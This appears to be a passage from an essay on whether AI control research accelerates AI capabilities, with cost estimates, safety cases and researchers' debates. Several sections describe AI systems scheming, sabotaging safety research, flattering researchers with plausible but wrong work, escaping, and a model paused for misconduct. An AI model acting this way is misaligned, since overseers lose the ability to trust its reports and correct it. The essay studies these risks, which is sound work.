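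The exchange did not settle how long the delay would have been. The critic also noticed that researchers sometimes defend their work as valuable because nobody else would do it, while calling it harmless because others would do it anyway. Both claims can be true only if they apply to different parts of the work, which is at least plausible for control. Engineers would probably have built verifiers and action filters without any control research, but commercial buyers have shown little interest in testing them against a deliberately hostile agent.

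RLHF also differs from control in how it spread. Christiano and his colleagues built it inside OpenAI and improved it until it was ready for products, so its effect did not depend much on publication. Researchers who publish a control method from outside an AI company have to persuade someone to build it again. Generalizing from RLHF may therefore lead people to overestimate the effect of an outside paper, although RLHF is a fair reason to worry that safety research inside the companies could speed up capabilities.

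### Whether engineers had the ideas first

The dates support the claim that engineers already had the main techniques before the first control paper. Researchers at OpenAI trained verifiers to choose between solutions to school mathematics problems in 2021. Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, which uses a loop of criticism and revision, in early 2023, and FrugalGPT appeared later that year. The first control paper, by researchers at Redwood Research, came out in December 2023.

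That paper therefore could not have caused the invention of trained verifiers, critique loops or language-model cascades. It could still have drawn attention to them, and later control papers could have improved them. A company already using a verifier might learn from control research how to calibrate it or combine it with a second one. The dates are strong evidence about where the general methods came from, but weak evidence about whether control research later improved them.

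Citations offer a rough check on those refinements. Kwok and colleagues' July 2026 paper on verifiers lists 88 references, and none is a control paper. Sun and colleagues, who compare their verifier with Kwok and colleagues' method, do not cite the 2023 control paper either. They do cite two papers on subjects close to control, as evidence that language models can be unreliable judges. One, from 2025, is about how similarities between models undermine AI oversight, and the other, from 2026, is about testing code monitors with a red team.

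Other kinds of safety research are easier to find in the citations of Kwok and colleagues, which include work on learning from human feedback and on rewarding individual steps of reasoning. Three of those papers list Christiano, Geoffrey Irving or Jan Leike as an author, and all three researchers led work on RLHF at OpenAI. So alignment research seems to have contributed to today's verifiers, but the citations suggest that the contribution came from research on training models rather than on control.

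Ideas also move from capabilities research to safety. Kwok and colleagues describe the "dual use" of their verifier's score, which can both track an agent's progress and warn that a run is failing. They built an extension for coding agents that displays the score so a user can pause or reverse the work. The warning may not be very clear, because the scores rose almost as steadily in failed runs as in successful ones. Still, a control researcher could adapt the display with little effort.

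### What citations leave out

Two reference lists are very little evidence. Suppose control research influenced 30% of verifier papers, and half of the influenced papers cited it. The chance that any one paper cited control research would be 15%, and the chance that neither of two papers did would be 0.85², or 72%. A sample would need 19 papers before the chance that none of them cited control research fell below 5%.

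The choice of papers matters too. The LEASH paper on handing tasks between agents cites research on overseeing misbehaving agents, and Google's paper on monitors for Gemini cites a 2023 control proposal. A broader search would probably find more citations like these.

More seriously, counting citations in academic papers misses ideas that engineers use inside companies without publishing anything. Ideas also spread through conversations, shared code and people changing jobs. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, grew out of CriticGPT, a project meant to help people oversee AI, and later became a product. Most of that history would not show up in citations.

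Citations can also exaggerate influence. Researchers often cite a paper because a reviewer would expect it, or because they found it after finishing their own work. Interviews with engineers about where a particular feature came from would be better evidence, if the engineers remembered accurately and their employers let them answer.

### A worked estimate

An invented example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose a control paper contains an idea worth one month of frontier progress, meaning that a leading company that adopts it reaches its next results a month early. There is a 10% chance that the paper causes the adoption. Without the paper, someone would have the same idea four months later. If G is the value of the idea and p is the chance that the paper causes its adoption, then

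expected lead = p · G = 0.1 × 30 days = 3 days

This lead lasts four months, after which the frontier is where it would have been without the paper. The three-day figure is an average over a 90% chance of no effect and a 10% chance of a one-month lead.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column spreads the lead over the two years after publication to allow for how long it lasts.

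| Assumption | Expected lead | Duration | Average over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 days | 4 months | 0.5 days |
| 1% chance of causing adoption | 0.3 days | 4 months | 0.05 days |
| 50% chance of causing adoption | 15 days | 4 months | 2.5 days |
| Idea worth one week | 0.7 days | 4 months | 0.1 days |
| Idea worth three months | 9 days | 4 months | 1.5 days |
| Rediscovery after one month | 3 days | 1 month | 0.1 days |
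| Rediscovery after one year | 3 days | 12 months | 1.5 days |

The chance that publication causes adoption matters most because it is the least certain of the three assumptions. Its range in the table changes the result by a factor of 50, compared with 12 or 13 for the other two. The dates and citations suggest that the chance is low for general methods such as best-of-n, but it could be much higher for a new, easily copied improvement to a verifier. If all three assumptions took their highest values, the lead would be 45 days for a year, which is large enough to consider before publication.

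The original example does not generalize to every control paper. If it did, twenty papers a year would contribute an expected 60 days of progress, or about a sixth of the frontier's total for that year, which is far too much for a small field that is not trying to advance capabilities. Christiano raised the same problem with his critic's estimate, since the effects of all the separate causes of AI progress cannot add up to more than the total.

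Starting from total AI progress gives a smaller estimate. If control researchers accidentally produced 0.5% of a year's progress, they would contribute just under two days of progress. If others would have made the same discoveries four months later, the frontier would at any time be about 0.6 days further ahead than it would otherwise be.

Both calculations assume that the lead disappears completely after rediscovery. Some of it might last if the company used its early results to start the next project sooner, especially if AI systems do a growing share of the research. If a tenth of the three-day lead lasted, powerful AI would arrive about seven hours earlier.

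The harm from speeding up AI capabilities by a day also depends on what people would have done with the extra time. Christiano thought that bringing the public reaction to ChatGPT forward by a week was not a major harm, partly because people had been doing little to reduce AI risk in 2018. More people now work on the problem, so losing a day probably does more harm than it did then.

### When control makes a risky model usable

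The stronger worry is that control makes a company willing to use a capable model it would otherwise hold back, even if no one copies a technique from a paper.

OpenAI's long-horizon model shows how control research can speed up AI capabilities. OpenAI paused access to the model because of its misconduct, then restored limited access in July 2026 with a real-time monitor added. The model had already found a faster way to train a small language model, so the monitor helped OpenAI resume using a system that could do capabilities research.

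A small increase in research speed can have a larger effect than publishing an idea. Suppose a model makes a company's research 10% faster, and better monitoring lets the company start using it 60 days earlier. The company gains six days of progress, twice the expected lead in the original example. This gain doesn't depend on a 10% chance of adoption, and it may remain even after someone else invents the same monitor.

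Published control research accounts for only part of the gain, because OpenAI had its own reasons to build the monitor and the staff to do it. If outside research had shortened the pause by two weeks, its share of the gain would be about 1.4 days. Without that research, OpenAI might also have restored access on the same date with a cruder monitor, in which case the research would have made the model safer to use but not available any sooner.

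What the company would otherwise have done can even reverse the effect:

| Without the control method, the company would | Effect of the method on capabilities | Effect of the method on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model without monitoring | Slows progress slightly, through computing costs and false alarms | Reduces the danger |
| Build a weaker monitor of its own | Speeds up progress if the better monitor allows wider use | Reduces the danger, unless wider use outweighs the better monitoring |
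| Keep the model out of use | Adds all of the model's useful work | Adds whatever danger the method fails to prevent |

Replacing approval prompts raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Anthropic claims that auto mode users ship 25% more pull requests, but this does not show that auto mode caused the difference.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before they continue training frontier models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. An important part of it would be evidence that monitoring and isolation work.

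If a company follows such a rule, training can continue only when both the technical preparation and the safety case are ready:

start date = the later of (technical preparation complete, safety case accepted)

Suppose technical preparation will be finished on 1 October and the safety case on 1 December. Control research that finishes the safety case a month earlier lets training start a month earlier. If the safety case would have been ready in September anyway, better control research does not change the start date. So under this rule, control research could have no effect on capabilities for a long time and then suddenly determine how fast they advance.

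This is a real drawback, but it does not make the rule or the research a mistake. A company under competitive pressure might weaken or ignore the rule if it had no practical way to satisfy it. Control research does harm when it makes a safety case more convincing without making the training much safer. Reviewers should therefore ask for miss rates from difficult adversarial tests and not accept the existence of a monitor as evidence of safety.

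### Wentworth's objection and the value of AI safety work

Control researchers usually justify using risky models by pointing to the safety work those models could do. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth doubts that this work would be good enough. He expects most of the danger to come from superintelligence, not from scheming by the earlier systems that control is designed for. The main task of those earlier systems is to help solve alignment for their successors, and he thinks they are more likely to fail by producing what he calls "slop", work that looks fine but is wrong, than by scheming.

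In the outcome he considers typical, a laboratory asks its AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces a plausible answer that nobody can test safely, and the laboratory believes it. The AI might also tell the researchers that their favourite ideas will work, or offer a convincing proof with a fatal gap. A tool that correctly showed the AI was not scheming would prevent none of this, and could make the researchers more confident in a bad answer.

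We can estimate roughly how much Wentworth's argument would reduce the value of control. Suppose scheming by early systems has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it doesn't, later systems have a 40% chance of causing one. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. Control that halves the early danger raises this to 0.975 × 0.6, or 58.5%. The gain is 1.5 percentage points rather than 2.5 because a world that survives the early systems may still fail later. That would still be a very large gain for one area of research, so his argument is a stronger reason to work on later dangers than to abandon control.

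Buck Shlegeris accepted many of the limitations but was not persuaded that control should receive less than about 20% of safety effort. He thinks preventing early systems from escaping or sabotaging research reduces risk in many situations. He also expects control to help with "moderately superintelligent" models, though he does not claim it is a complete plan. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but had not yet debated it. They disagree about how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to prevent.

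Other commenters discussed whether control would help safety research more than capabilities research. If a scheming model sabotages a share s of some kind of work, and control prevents all of the sabotage, useful output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Suppose the model would sabotage half of its safety research and a tenth of its capabilities research. Control would then double useful safety research but increase useful capabilities research by only 11%. If the rates were reversed, capabilities research would benefit more.

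A scheming model might sabotage safety research more than capabilities research because it may want to keep people from learning how to control it. Poor safety research is also harder to detect, since capabilities research has clearer measures of success. But the model might also fear that a more powerful successor would not share its goals, and so hold back capabilities research as well. None of the commenters had evidence about the actual rates of sabotage. The calculation also assumes that the company would have used the model without control. If the company would have kept the model out of use, the balance depends mainly on how it divides the model's time.

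OpenAI already spends some of this time on safety by having its strongest models test whether its research systems can contain them. A failed containment test is easy to recognise, so slop is less of a problem there than in theoretical alignment research. This is a better reason to use risky models for such tests than a general hope that they will solve alignment.

Wentworth's objection also makes the externality harder to avoid, because reducing slop requires better ways to tell whether difficult work is correct, and these would improve capabilities research too. Shlegeris would like people to study how to get useful work from models that are not scheming, but he does not count this as a control problem. The research that would best answer Wentworth is therefore also the most likely to speed up AI. Research aimed only at scheming speeds it up less but does not address his main concern.

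### Kulveit's worry about missed warnings

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argued in March 2025 that control could increase existential risk. In his view, control has little to prevent if alignment is going well. If alignment is going badly, control may stop the moderate failures that would have alerted the public and governments, but not later attempts by much more capable systems.

The Hugging Face incident gives this argument some support. OpenAI tightened its safeguards considerably after the attack. If its current monitors had been in place and staff had acted on their alerts, OpenAI might have prevented the breach and then made fewer changes.

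Control can also provide warnings, because a monitor that stops an attack records what the agent tried to do, often in more detail than investigators could recover after the damage. OpenAI published an account of its long-horizon model's misconduct even though the consequences were minor. But a company can hide a prevented attack much more easily than one that harms outsiders, and people may take a prevented attack less seriously. Requiring companies to report serious attempts that their monitors stop would give much of the same warning without the harm.
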